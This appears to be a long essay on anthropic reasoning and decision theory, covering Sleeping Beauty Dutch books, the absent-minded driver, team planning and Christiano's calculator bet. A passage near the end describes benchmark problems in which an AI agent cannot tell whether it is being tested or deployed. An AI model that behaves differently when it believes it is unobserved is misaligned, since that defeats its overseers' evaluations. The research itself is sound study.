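A thirder who follows CDT includes *n*(*w*) in her probabilities. A halfer who follows EDT includes it in the payoff instead, because she expects to make the same bet *n*(*w*) times. A thirder who follows EDT includes it in both, which is double counting, and a halfer who follows CDT includes it in neither. Briggs used the equivalence of the first two combinations, which each count wakings once, to prove that both are immune to Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and in variants of it.

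Judging Beauty by what a clever bookmaker could do to her can be unfair, as an example from Hitchcock shows. On Sunday, a thirder accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday only, the bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. If she accepts, she again loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. But this works only if somebody knows that it is Monday. If Beauty knows the bookmaker's rule, she can infer the day from the offer, and she refuses.

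The bookmaker in the table needs no such advantage, since he could go to sleep and lose his memory alongside Beauty and still make every offer. She could know his whole plan in advance and still accept. This suggests that her way of deciding is at fault, although *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that such losses are a reason to commit beforehand, not to change one's beliefs.

### An irrelevant colour

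Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Michael Titelbaum's version, *Technicolor Beauty*, changes this by adding a piece of coloured paper. A second coin, independent of the first, determines whether she sees red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse.

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees red. Three equally likely results of the two tosses remain possible: heads with red on Monday, tails with red on Monday, and tails with red on Tuesday. A halfer who only rules out worlds in which nobody sees red now gives heads a probability of 1/3, and would do the same after seeing blue. Dora's copies had the same problem when they tossed coins before answering.

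If Beauty follows EDT and thinks she would answer the same way whichever colour she saw, Briggs's waking bet is now worth $0 to her instead of −$5. She accepts it once the sweetener is added, so halfers who follow EDT are no longer safe.

One could blame this on the halfer's rule rather than on EDT. John Pittard has argued for a version of halving that keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 whatever colour Beauty sees. Conitzer therefore designed an experiment in which halfers and thirders agree about the probabilities.

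Beauty now wakes on both days, whatever happens. One coin decides whether her room on Monday is white or black. Another decides whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet on whether there will be a grey room. He offers a different bet each time she wakes in a white or black room, but nothing in a grey one. The four possible sequences are equally likely:

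| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the first bet, which gains 1 on average. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the last sequence. Each of the other three contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders both give each of them 1/3. Pittard's version of halving gives the same result.

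Under CDT, the waking bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and Beauty refuses it. Under EDT, accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black room, since the two rooms have the same role in the experiment. The bet is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4. She accepts it in the white room and, by the same reasoning, in the black room, and she loses 2 for certain.

Before the experiment, always accepting the waking bet is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. In the white room, Beauty considers what she does in black rooms but has ruled out "black, grey", the one sequence in which accepting in a black room costs her money. EDT went wrong in the same way with the three-sided coin. A link between identical situations leads to double counting only if the probabilities already include the number of wakings, which is why halving could correct the error. Here each colour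 occurs at most once in any sequence, so there is no double counting for halving to correct.

A follower of EDT could escape the Dutch book by treating a choice as evidence only about situations that she can't tell apart from this one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. We can also add to the story a brain examination showing that the colour of the room doesn't affect Beauty's decisions. The Dutch book works even if the link between her decisions is imperfect, as long as accepting in one room raises the probability of accepting in the other by more than a third.

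The same sure loss can occur without forgetting. Conitzer replaces Beauty with twins who share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have been in a white room, and the other whenever she would have been in a black room. Each twin remembers everything but can't talk to the other. The probabilities and payoffs stay the same, so twins who follow EDT also lose 2 for certain. Conitzer grants that a sure loss is less clearly irrational for two people than for one, since rational people often fail to cooperate. But the usual examples involve people who want different things, while the twins have the same goal.

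Zhang argues that CDT is inappropriate in the Sleeping Beauty problem. If that is right, thirders are exposed to a Dutch book. But halfers cannot simply adopt EDT instead, because Conitzer's bets work against EDT whether halfers or thirders are right about the original problem.

### The absent-minded driver

Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes, but in a problem that Piccione and Rubinstein devised, a person's choices affect how many decisions they face.

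A driver sits in a bar and plans his trip home. The motorway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². The plan is worth

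4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

| Probability of continuing | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante value | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1 |

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. The driver adopts it and sets off.

When he comes to an intersection, he asks how likely it is to be the first. In nine typical trips under this plan, he reaches the first intersection nine times and the second six times, so the probability is 9/15, or 0.6. He now reconsiders his plan. If he uses a new probability *p* from here on, he expects

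0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × [4(1 − *p*) + *p*].

This is highest when *p* is 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 gives only 1.6, so he wants to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 from the start averages only 1.

The calculation varies what he does now and later but holds fixed what he did earlier. It keeps the 0.4 chance that he has already passed the first exit, which is correct only if he continued there with probability 2/3. If he accepts this reasoning now, he would also have accepted it at the first intersection, and he would then have been much less likely to reach the second.

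He could look for a plan he would never want to revise in this way. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, report that the only such plan is to exit with probability 5/9. It is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he made in the bar, so a plan he would never want to revise is not necessarily a good one.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that there is no paradox, because the driver can decide only what to do at the intersection where he is and should hold his behaviour at the other one fixed. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. If he exits now, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the first intersection, his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If it is the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He has no reason to prefer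 either action, so he may as well randomise as he planned.

This is CDT, and it removes the driver's reason to change plans. But Piccione and Rubinstein asked why he should treat a change of mind as a single event. He faces the same situation at the other intersection, so what he does now seems to be good evidence of what he does there. They concluded that several analyses are reasonable, and that the standard model of such problems doesn't specify what a person can control at the moment of choice.

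The driver's expectation also rises from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 on the road, although he has learned nothing surprising. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) observe in *The Forgetful Passenger* that an absent-minded person's probabilities may change without new information. Of the nine typical trips, three end at the first exit, two at home and four at the motel, for a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 per trip. If the driver wrote down the eventual payoff at every intersection, his fifteen entries would total 24, or 1.6 each. The average is higher because the better trips contribute two entries each and the worst only one, just as the $1,000 donations appeared in nine notebooks.

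### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

Tewolde and colleagues state the two successful combinations for any forgetful person. *Generalised thirding* gives each situation a probability proportional to how often one would be in it, which is how the driver arrived at 0.6. *Generalised double halving* gives each complete course of events its ordinary probability if it includes the present situation at least once, so a trip that passes two intersections gets no extra weight.

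The driver can safely combine double halving with EDT. He assumes that he uses the same probability at the other intersection, even if he has already passed it. Every trip reaches at least one intersection, so being at one rules nothing out, and the value of choosing *p* is 4*p* − 3*p*². He picks 2/3, which maximizes this value. He can also combine thirding with CDT, which gives him the two equal values of 1.6.

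Mixing the pairs costs him money. For the last row of this table, assume that he divides the probability of each trip equally between the intersections on it:

| Belief rule and decision theory | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding with CDT | 0.67 | 1.333 |
| Double halving with EDT | 0.67 | 1.333 |
| Thirding with EDT | 0.53 | 1.275 |
| Double halving with CDT | 0.74 | 1.316 |

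In any problem of this kind, both successful pairs, double halving with EDT and thirding with CDT, permit the plan with the highest ex ante value. Thirding with CDT permits every plan that double halving with EDT permits, but the reverse isn't true. Both may also permit plans that are worse than the best one. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, the best plan is worth 1.25, but double halving with EDT also permits a plan worth 1, and thirding with CDT permits one worth 0.

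CDT recommends no change to the plan in that example because the large prize requires different actions at two moments that the person can't tell apart, while the plan prescribes a third action at both, so changing only one action achieves nothing. EDT avoids this problem by changing both together, but it still revises the plan for only one kind of situation at a time. If Beauty wins $10 for choosing A in both a white and a black room, $5 for choosing B in both, and nothing if her choices differ, then when she plans to choose B in both, she has no reason to change her choice in either room alone.

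The version of EDT in these results links only situations that the person can't tell apart. Someone who follows it therefore refuses Conitzer's waking bet, but the refusal depends on the assumption that Conitzer calls unreasonable. If the person never faces the same situation twice in one course of events, as in Conitzer's experiment with coloured rooms, this version of EDT always recommends the same choice as CDT.

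### Choosers who are only partly alike

The driver's two decisions come from the same plan. When different people reason similarly, their choices are usually less closely linked. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT with thirding can still recommend the best plan in those cases if the chooser adopts suitable beliefs about who they might be.

They begin with a Newcomb predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Such a predictor could work by tossing a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. On tails, the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the chooser and fills the box only if the simulated person takes that box alone. The chooser can't tell whether they are real or simulated, so the problem resembles Sleeping Beauty, with one decision on heads and two on tails.

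A thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation. If they are, taking one box causes the predictor to put in a million dollars, and otherwise it costs them $1,000. Under CDT, taking one box is therefore worth about $332,667 more than taking both (1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000). This is the ex ante advantage of $499,000 divided by 1.5, the average number of decisions, so CDT now recommends the best plan.

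The predictor needn't run simulations, because only the way the other party's behaviour depends on the chooser's own matters. Suppose a chooser cooperates with probability *p* and thinks that their twin will then cooperate with probability *F*(*p*). If *F* is a suitable polynomial, the chooser can represent the twin exactly as someone who runs a few simulations and responds to the results. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the twin runs three simulations, then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. The twin has to choose twice, so there are six simulated choosers and one real one, and the chooser assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one.

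If *F* is continuous but not a suitable polynomial, one can approximate it with a series of increasingly accurate simulation models. The best plans in those models approach the best plans in the real problem. If *F* also has a slope everywhere, one can instead use a method that Cooper and colleagues call *generalised generalised thirding*, which needs no simulations. CDT combined with this method always accepts the best plan, though it may accept other plans too, as with ordinary thirding.

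The approach fails when *F* jumps. Suppose a predictor fills the box if the chooser's probability of taking one box is at least 50%, and leaves it empty otherwise. The best plan is to take one box exactly half the time, which secures the million dollars and wins the extra $1,000 half the time. CDT will randomise only if the two actions seem equally good. If taking one box were worth a million to the simulated chooser, the chooser would need to assign probability 1/1,001 to being simulated. With $2,000 in the transparent box, that probability would have to be 1/501, but the amount of money in a box shouldn't affect the chooser's belief about whether they are simulated.

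Cooper and colleagues conclude that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of such beliefs makes CDT always compatible with the best plan. They also have to assume that, once everyone's policies are fixed, chance determines each action independently. UDT has no difficulty with jumps because it compares whole policies and doesn't require the two actions to look equally good.

### A team as one forgetful person

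In many cases, a forgetful person is exactly analogous to a group. As Piccione and Rubinstein note, the mathematician Isbell suggested in 1957 that one could view a decision maker with imperfect memory as an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act on different occasions.

A team can be treated as one person if a single coordinator makes every member's decisions in turn, seeing only what that member sees. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this construction. In the marble game, the coordinator looks at Ann's marble and decides whether she presses the button, then forgets both and looks at Bob's marble. In the jury, the coordinator examines the three signals in the same way. Every plan the team could agree on is also a plan for the coordinator, with the same ex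 ante value.

The conversion also works in reverse. A team can replace a person who forgets, with a different member for each state of information in which that person might have to choose. Each member then makes one decision and has nothing to forget. Carminati and colleagues prove this for problems in which everyone knows how many moves have taken place, which excludes the absent-minded driver. He faces two decisions in the same state of information, so one team member would have to make both.

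If two separate people made the driver's decisions, they could do better than he does. Itzhak Gilboa analysed the problem as a game between two agents, either of whom might have to act first. In one stable outcome, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues acts first and they get home, so they average 2. The driver can't achieve this because he can't tell which agent he is.

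The same difference explains why randomising helped some of the earlier groups. Isbell proved that a forgetful person can gain from randomising at each decision, rather than following a definite plan, only if they might face the same state of information more than once. The jurors likewise needed to randomise only when they all had to use the same rule.

A team that faces an opponent may need shared randomness instead. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one member sees a secret bit (0 or 1) and sends a public signal. A teammate and an opponent both guess the bit, and the team wins if only the teammate is right. If the members secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the signal will be true or false, the teammate always guesses correctly, while the opponent learns nothing and is right half the time. The team then wins half its games, whereas without the coin it can guarantee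 winning only a quarter.

Forgetting information is also different from forgetting an instruction. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see the battlefield but can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery, though he may still be able to tell them whether to fire. A real team with even a very limited channel for instructions is less forgetful than the coordinator who represents it.

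### Finding the best plan

For one person with a perfect memory, a computer can find the best plan in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that if the person forgets, deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast general method would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* adds that the problem remains NP-hard even if the answer may be off by up to about an eighth of the range of payoffs. By the equivalence, finding the best plan for a team with private information is just as hard.

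Finding a plan that is acceptable under one of the successful pairs is easier. A reasonably fast method can do it if small errors are tolerable, although for EDT with double halving this holds only when each decision has a limited number of options. The resulting plan may be poor, however. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan among those acceptable under either pair is again NP-hard.

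Planning for a team can be much easier when its members share most of their information. Carminati and colleagues convert a forgetful player's problem into one with perfect memory by tracking what all the team members know in common. The size of their representation is at most roughly the number of positions in the original game multiplied by (*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1), where *b* is the largest number of options at any decision and *k* measures how much information the members don't share. This is manageable when *k* is small, but each increase of 1 in *k* multiplies the bound by *b* + 1.

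They argued that this bound was close to the best possible, but the argument assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The argument therefore no longer holds, although neither refutation supplies a better method for teams. The NP-hardness results still stand because they never relied on the hypothesis.

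Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first standard set of test problems for forgetful decision makers. Some of the 61 problems are like the game Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that misses, just as a system might have to delete private information about people it has rejected. Others concern an AI agent that can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use. These closely resemble the driver's problem, because the agent reaches real use only if it has behaved well in every test. The rest are random.

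The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find the best plan if it finishes, with faster methods that search only for plans acceptable under CDT with thirding. *Gradient descent* repeatedly changes the plan a little in the direction that improves it most. AMSGrad refines this by adapting the size of each step. *Regret matching* keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the current plan, then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. RM+, a variant, also resets any negative total to zero after each round.

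| Method | Problems finished within the limits | Problems where it found the best plan of any method, or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| RM+ | 55 | 43 |

Gurobi could finish only small problems. On a test problem with about 13,000 positions, it took more than four minutes, while RM+ found an equally good plan in one second. On a problem with four million positions, RM+ took seven minutes and gradient descent took 45 minutes. RM+ also needs no tuning, whereas the researchers tried 27 settings of AMSGrad for each problem and reported the best result.

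These methods can still settle on a poor plan. On a random problem with 35,000 positions, Gurobi ran out of time but had found a plan worth 1.00, while the faster methods stopped at plans worth between 0.92 and 0.95. The researchers also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching stop at a plan that can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

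## Many copies and one unreliable calculator

Paul Christiano found the same conflict in his *calculator bet*, from *EDT with updating double counts*. The bet requires only a large universe and an imperfect source of evidence, with no forgetting, coloured rooms or organiser choosing whom to ask.

Dora wonders whether some whole number has a square that leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. X is the statement that such a number exists. X is true, but Dora hasn't worked that out and gives it a probability of 50%. She types the question into a calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It displays "true", so she now gives X a probability of 99%. Someone then offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

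If Dora is alone, the bet is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01, so she should refuse it. With a 99% chance of winning, she should risk no more than $99 to win $1.

Now suppose the universe contains a very large number *N* of exact copies of Dora. Each has typed the same question into her own calculator, and each cares about the total winnings of all the copies. Those who see "true" get the same offer and will all give the same answer.

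| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Copies who see "true" | 0.99*N* | 0.01*N* |
| Their total if they all bet | +$0.99*N* | −$10*N* |
| Probability before using the calculator | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after seeing "true" | 99% | 1% |

After updating, a follower of EDT weights the totals by the probabilities in the last row. Her expected total is 0.99 × 0.99*N* − 0.01 × 10*N* = +$0.88*N*, so she accepts the bet. Under the prior, the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.99*N* − 0.5 × 10*N*, or about −$4.5*N*.

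To see which figure matches what the copies win or lose, suppose 100 copies each face 200 statements, half of them true. On the true statements, copies see "true" 9,900 times and win $1 each time. On the false ones, they see "true" 100 times and lose $1,000 each time. The copies who bet are right 99% of the time, as they believed, but together they lose $90,100.

### Where the second 99 comes from

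The updated copy would accept even worse terms. She breaks even when she risks $9,801 for each dollar she might win, so she bets as if X were 99.99% likely. The figure is 99 × 99 because she applies a factor of 99 twice. Conditioning on the display multiplies the odds of X by 99. She then counts the copies who would bet with her, and there are 99 times as many of them if X is true.

In symbols, let *u*(*w*) be the payoff of one bet in world *w*, and *o* the observation "true". The updated calculation is

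Σ*w* [P(*w*) P(*o*|*w*) / P(*o*)] × *N* P(*o*|*w*) *u*(*w*),

while the ex ante value is

Σ*w* P(*w*) × *N* P(*o*|*w*) *u*(*w*).

The likelihood P(*o*|*w*) appears twice in the first and once in the second. The prior appears once in both, so the first squares only the evidence. If Dora had started at 10%, her odds after using the calculator should have been 11 to 1, but she would bet at 1,089 to 1. Dividing responsibility among the linked copies, as the deciders could, would cancel one of the two likelihood factors.

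There are *N* copies whether X is true or false, so the result can't come from a rule that favours worlds with more people. SIA gives X a probability of 99%, and so does SSA if the reference class is all the copies. The two worlds differ only in how many copies have made a particular observation. In a big enough universe, the same is true of almost any evidence, such as a thermometer reading or a medical test result.

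### What the error needs

Christiano assumes that Dora has impartial values, so she values a dollar won by another copy as much as one she wins herself. He also assumes that many copies face the same decision, which he finds plausible for several reasons, the best being a popular interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Finally, he assumes that Dora treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, and that she updates first, then compares actions by EDT. He chose a mathematical statement because its truth is the same for every copy.

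The universe need not be very big. Suppose the calculators err independently. When Dora sees "true", she counts herself plus 99% of the others if X is true, and herself plus 1% of them if it is false:

| Number of copies, including Dora | Most she will risk to win $1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $99 |
| 2 | $195 |
| 12 | $1,060 |
| 100 | $4,926 |
| 1,000 | $8,918 |
| No limit | $9,801 |

The right figure is $99 in every row. Twelve copies are enough to make the bet at $1,000 look attractive.

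The links can also be weak. If Dora's accepting raises the chance of acceptance by only one percentage point for each other copy who saw "true", she will take the bet once there are about a thousand other copies, because their combined winnings far exceed her own.

The double counting arises when people see different evidence but make the same choice, so she needs the calculators to fail separately. If one hidden fault affected them all, every copy would see the same display, and *N* copies would bet whether or not X was true. Conditioning on the display would still give X a probability of 99%, but the number of copies betting would add no further weight to X. EDT would value the bet at −$9.01*N* and refuse it.

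Whether to update also depends on impartiality, and Christiano thinks some disputes about updating are really disputes about what a person values. He imagines two copies, A and B, in separate worlds, each with a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. Before they know which is which, both should press. Once A has seen the letter "A", she still has reason to press if she cares about B, but none if she cares only about people who have seen what she has seen. Both could gain by promising beforehand to value each other's welfare, and the fair promise is obvious because they start out identical.

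### Taking 99% out instead of putting it in

One of the two factors of 99 must be removed. CDT leaves out the count of other copies and keeps the posterior. Each copy then values her own bet at −$9.01 and refuses it, which is the right choice for the group because the bets are additive.

Christiano finds EDT convincing, so he keeps the count and gives up the posterior. If Dora cares about everyone who decides with her, she has to add up their results, which gives more weight to worlds that contain more of them. He argues that an evidential agent should calculate with the prior and treat updating as a description of the result. With the prior, Dora accepts a bet that risks *L* dollars to win $1 whenever 0.5 × 0.99*N* > 0.5 × 0.01*N* × *L*, that is, whenever *L* is less than 99. An onlooker would conclude that she believed X at 99%.

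This sounds extreme because conditioning is such a basic part of reasoning. Christiano answers that the usual arguments for it are about betting. Some count the observers across possible worlds who would have seen what you saw, and others show that people who don't condition will accept a Dutch book. These arguments show how Dora should bet, and perhaps what she herself should expect to see next. But they don't show which probabilities she should put into a sum over all her copies, where nothing has been counted yet. He sees cause and effect the same way, as something that helps to describe good decisions but isn't an ingredient of them.

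SSA with the narrowest reference class leads to the same bets, though it rules out only worlds where nobody sees "true". The probability of X is then 99% with one copy, 91% with ten, 61% with a hundred, and practically 50% with a thousand, because with that many copies some calculator will almost certainly display "true" even if X is false. It is odd for Dora's trust in her calculator to depend on how many other people own one. But her bets are right for any number of copies, because a world where nobody sees "true" contributes nothing to the total.

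In a really large universe, this rule also avoids the problem that coin tosses caused for the copies in green rooms. If there are enough copies, every sequence of tosses turns up whether X is true or false, so the tosses rule nothing out. In smaller worlds the problem remains, and Conitzer had already shown that such a rule can lead a follower of EDT into a sure loss. Finnveden, a researcher who took part in the discussion, finds Conitzer's argument stronger than Christiano's. He concludes that EDT should not be combined with any updating on observations, even the little the narrowest rule allows.

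Experience does not necessarily correct the error. A comment on *EDT with updating double counts* considers copies of a program that learns by trial and error, repeating whatever has brought it a high score. Each copy's score is the total for all the copies. When a bet wins, 99% of the copies have just accepted it and learn to do so again, but when it loses, only 1% have accepted it and learn not to. The copies therefore become more likely to bet, even though they lose money on average.

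### Whether the bet is good after all

One reader defended the updated calculation, arguing that the other copies' bets are real consequences of Dora's decision and that the display helps by determining which copies bet. In the reader's modified game, if Dora bets, all *N* copies bet, each on whatever her own calculator displays. Then 99% of them win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, so the total is −$9.01*N* whether X is true or false, and nobody should want this bet. In the original game, the copies who see "false" stay out, and if X is true, these are exactly the copies who would have lost in the modified game.

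The reader is right about where the improvement comes from. Keeping those copies out saves $10*N* if X is true and gives up $0.99*N* if X is false. But the size of the improvement depends on the probability of X. At 99%, it is worth about $9.89*N*, enough to turn the loss into a gain of $0.88*N*. At 50%, it is about $4.5*N*, which only halves the loss. So the reply still depends on 99% being the right weight, and the 200 statements suggest that it isn't.

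Another reader drew the opposite lesson. If Dora started at 50%, a copy who sees "false" will reason about betting against X just as Dora reasons about betting on it. Someone who cares about all the copies and can predict all of them should therefore include the copies who see "false". The changed game then describes the real choice. Its total is −$9.01*N* in both worlds, so which probability Dora uses makes no difference, and she will risk no more than $99.

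That works here, but it relies on the symmetry. If nobody offers a bet to the copies who see "false", they have nothing to decide, and including them changes nothing.

### When the evidence is a proof

A third reader asked whether an evidential agent could at least change its mind by reasoning, without observing anything, and the answer was discouraging. The reader simplified the example in April 2026 and added a set of bets in May.

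Let X now mean that two unrelated mathematical statements, each 50% likely to be true, are both true. Half the copies try to prove the first statement and half try to prove the second. Every copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds, but none has time to try both. Dora proves the first, so she raises her probability for X from 25% to 50% and should bet on X only at even odds or better.

Suppose she thinks her decision is linked to the decisions of the copies who proved the second statement. If X is true, all the copies have a proof and will bet with her. If X is false, only the copies who worked on her statement have a proof. The stakes look twice as high if X is true, so she is willing to risk $2 to win $1.

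For every pair of copies, one working on each statement, there are four equally likely cases. If both statements are true, the pair wins $2. If only one is true, which happens in two of the cases, the pair loses $2. If neither is true, they don't bet. On average, a pair loses 50 cents.

A bookmaker can exploit this:

| | X is true | Only Dora's statement is true | Dora's statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
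| Bet before the attempted proof | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | $0 |
| Bet after a successful proof | +$0.70 | −$1.20 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | $0 |

She accepts the first bet because its two possible results are equally likely. After the proof, she values the second bet at 0.5 × 2 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 1.20 = +10 cents. She can lose money overall but never make any. Another reader noticed that these bets are almost the same as the ones Conitzer offered his twins.

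The same reader doubted that the result depends on proofs. If we replaced the two statements with two facts about the cosmos, and each proof with a decisive experiment, all the numbers would stay the same. The result depends on whose decisions Dora counts as linked to hers. If she counts only those of copies who proved the same statement, she bets at even odds, as she should.

This makes it harder to repair EDT by adjusting the links. In the calculator bet, once Dora has updated, she goes wrong if she counts only the copies who saw what she saw, and is right if she also counts those who saw the opposite. The reverse is true with the proofs, where it is right to count only the copies who saw the same thing.

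### Buying a ticket and making copies

Finnveden raised a more extravagant objection to EDT combined with SIA. Dora has $10 for a charity and cares only about how much it receives. She can donate the money now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. The ticket is worth $1 on average, so she should donate.

But Dora can also cheaply make copies of herself in any state of mind. She considers a plan called *buy and copy*. She would buy the ticket and, if it wins, make 1,000 copies in exactly the state of mind she is in now, while still deciding. If it loses, she would make none.

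Under SIA, she now asks how many people would be in her present situation if she followed the plan. There would be 1,001 if the ticket wins and one if it loses. The probability of winning, given that she follows the plan, is therefore

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 = 91%.

The charity can expect $91 from buy and copy but only $10 from an immediate donation, so she buys the ticket. She would buy it with as few as eleven copies instead of 1,000, and ten would make the two options equal. Finnveden calls this a pretty decisive argument against such versions of EDT, though he allows that someone might improve them. According to a later addition to the discussion, which credits Vivek Hebbar, a scheme combining this idea with a Dutch book also works against SSA with EDT.

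The example differs from the calculator bet in that the charity gets a single prize of $100 however many copies there are, so the number of copies affects the expected payoff only through the probability. The plan is absurd because Dora raises her own probability of having won by deciding what to do after a win.

Jesse Clifton therefore blames EDT. It always favours the action that would be the best news, and buy and copy produces good news but no money. Clifton grants that SIA contributes to the oddity, but thinks we should judge SIA separately. Theories such as *functional decision theory*, which evaluate actions by what would happen if one's reasoning came out differently, would not recommend buy and copy, because making copies can't change which ticket wins. Clifton suggests considering such a theory while continuing to update.

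This deals with the lottery but does not change the answer to the calculator bet. Functional decision theory treats Dora's choice as fixing the answer of everyone who runs the same reasoning. If she has also updated to 99%, she will count 0.99*N* bets in one world and 0.01*N* in the other, and accept, as a follower of EDT does. The updated answer does not strike Clifton as obviously wrong or clearly worse than deciding by the prior, so Clifton can accept it.

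### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni makes the fullest case for that view in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He accepts the arithmetic and questions whether anything is wrong with it.

His advice to commit beforehand, or else to go by what one now knows, applies to Dora. Before she uses the calculator, EDT values a policy of betting on "true" at −$4.5*N*, so she should commit to refusing the bet if she can. If she hasn't committed, she should bet once she sees "true". EDT ranks the available actions, and a commitment removes some of them. An agent who updates can therefore avoid the loss whenever it has a real chance to commit beforehand.

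One objection is that beliefs ought to guide action, and that Dora can't hold a belief if she would bind herself not to act on it. DiGiovanni answers that the belief still guides every decision she hasn't bound herself on.

He also argues that what Dora believes about X shouldn't depend on her decision theory or her values. If she cared only about her own money, there would be no double counting and she could safely update to 99%. If she then became more generous, she would have to return to 50%, though she had learned nothing about mathematics. If she were unsure whether EDT or CDT was right, she would have to be unsure how much to update.

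Christiano has a partial answer, because he accepts using the word "belief" for the odds at which someone would bet. In that sense, both the selfish and the generous Dora believe X at 99%, and only the number they use in the calculation differs. DiGiovanni wants a belief to be more than that. He asks us to imagine someone who makes only one decision in their life, so no bookmaker can exploit them and their luck can't average out over time. He thinks some beliefs would surely still be more reasonable than others. Christiano allows principles such as simplicity to shape the prior, and DiGiovanni sees no reason why such principles should apply to priors but not to ways of updating.

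In his own argument for updating, DiGiovanni splits the probability of "I see *true*" in a given world into two factors: the chance that I exist there, and the share of observers there who see "true". If my existence was certain in any suitable world, the result is SSA with a wide reference class. If it was more likely in worlds with more observers, the result is SIA. The calculator bet has the same number of observers in both worlds, so the first factor cancels and the second gives odds of 99 to 1. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that I was equally likely to be any of the observers, which defenders of the narrowest reference class deny.

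A critic compared combining SIA and EDT to combining two recipes for purple paint. One recipe adds red before the blue and the other adds it afterwards. Either recipe makes purple, but someone who combines them adds red twice and gets the wrong colour. DiGiovanni replied that this assumes SIA and EDT are recipes for the same thing, when SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do. He added that he never set out to match the ex ante plan.

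He develops the reply in *Against dynamic consistency*, drawing on Hedden, in *Time-slice rationality*, who holds that a person's earlier and later selves are related, as far as rationality is concerned, much as two different people are. If Beauty's Sunday bet and her waking bet together lose money, two agents with different evidence have each done their best, and neither controlled the whole sequence. Merely intending something doesn't bind the later self, and in some anthropic cases there was no earlier self to do the binding. (Hedden's view also conflicts with conditionalization as a rule for getting from old beliefs to new ones, so a defender of updating who adopts it has to argue from present evidence alone.)

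This is a better answer to the Dutch books than to the calculator bet. Dora makes only one bet, so there is no earlier bet for a later self to spoil, and the copies who make it have the same evidence and aims. The copies don't face a certain loss either, since they win if X is true. They lose on average because all of them, in either world, follow a rule that overrates the evidence. DiGiovanni can still say that Dora needn't care about an average that includes a world she now thinks is 99% unlikely. Someone who thinks she is choosing a rule for all the copies will disagree, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

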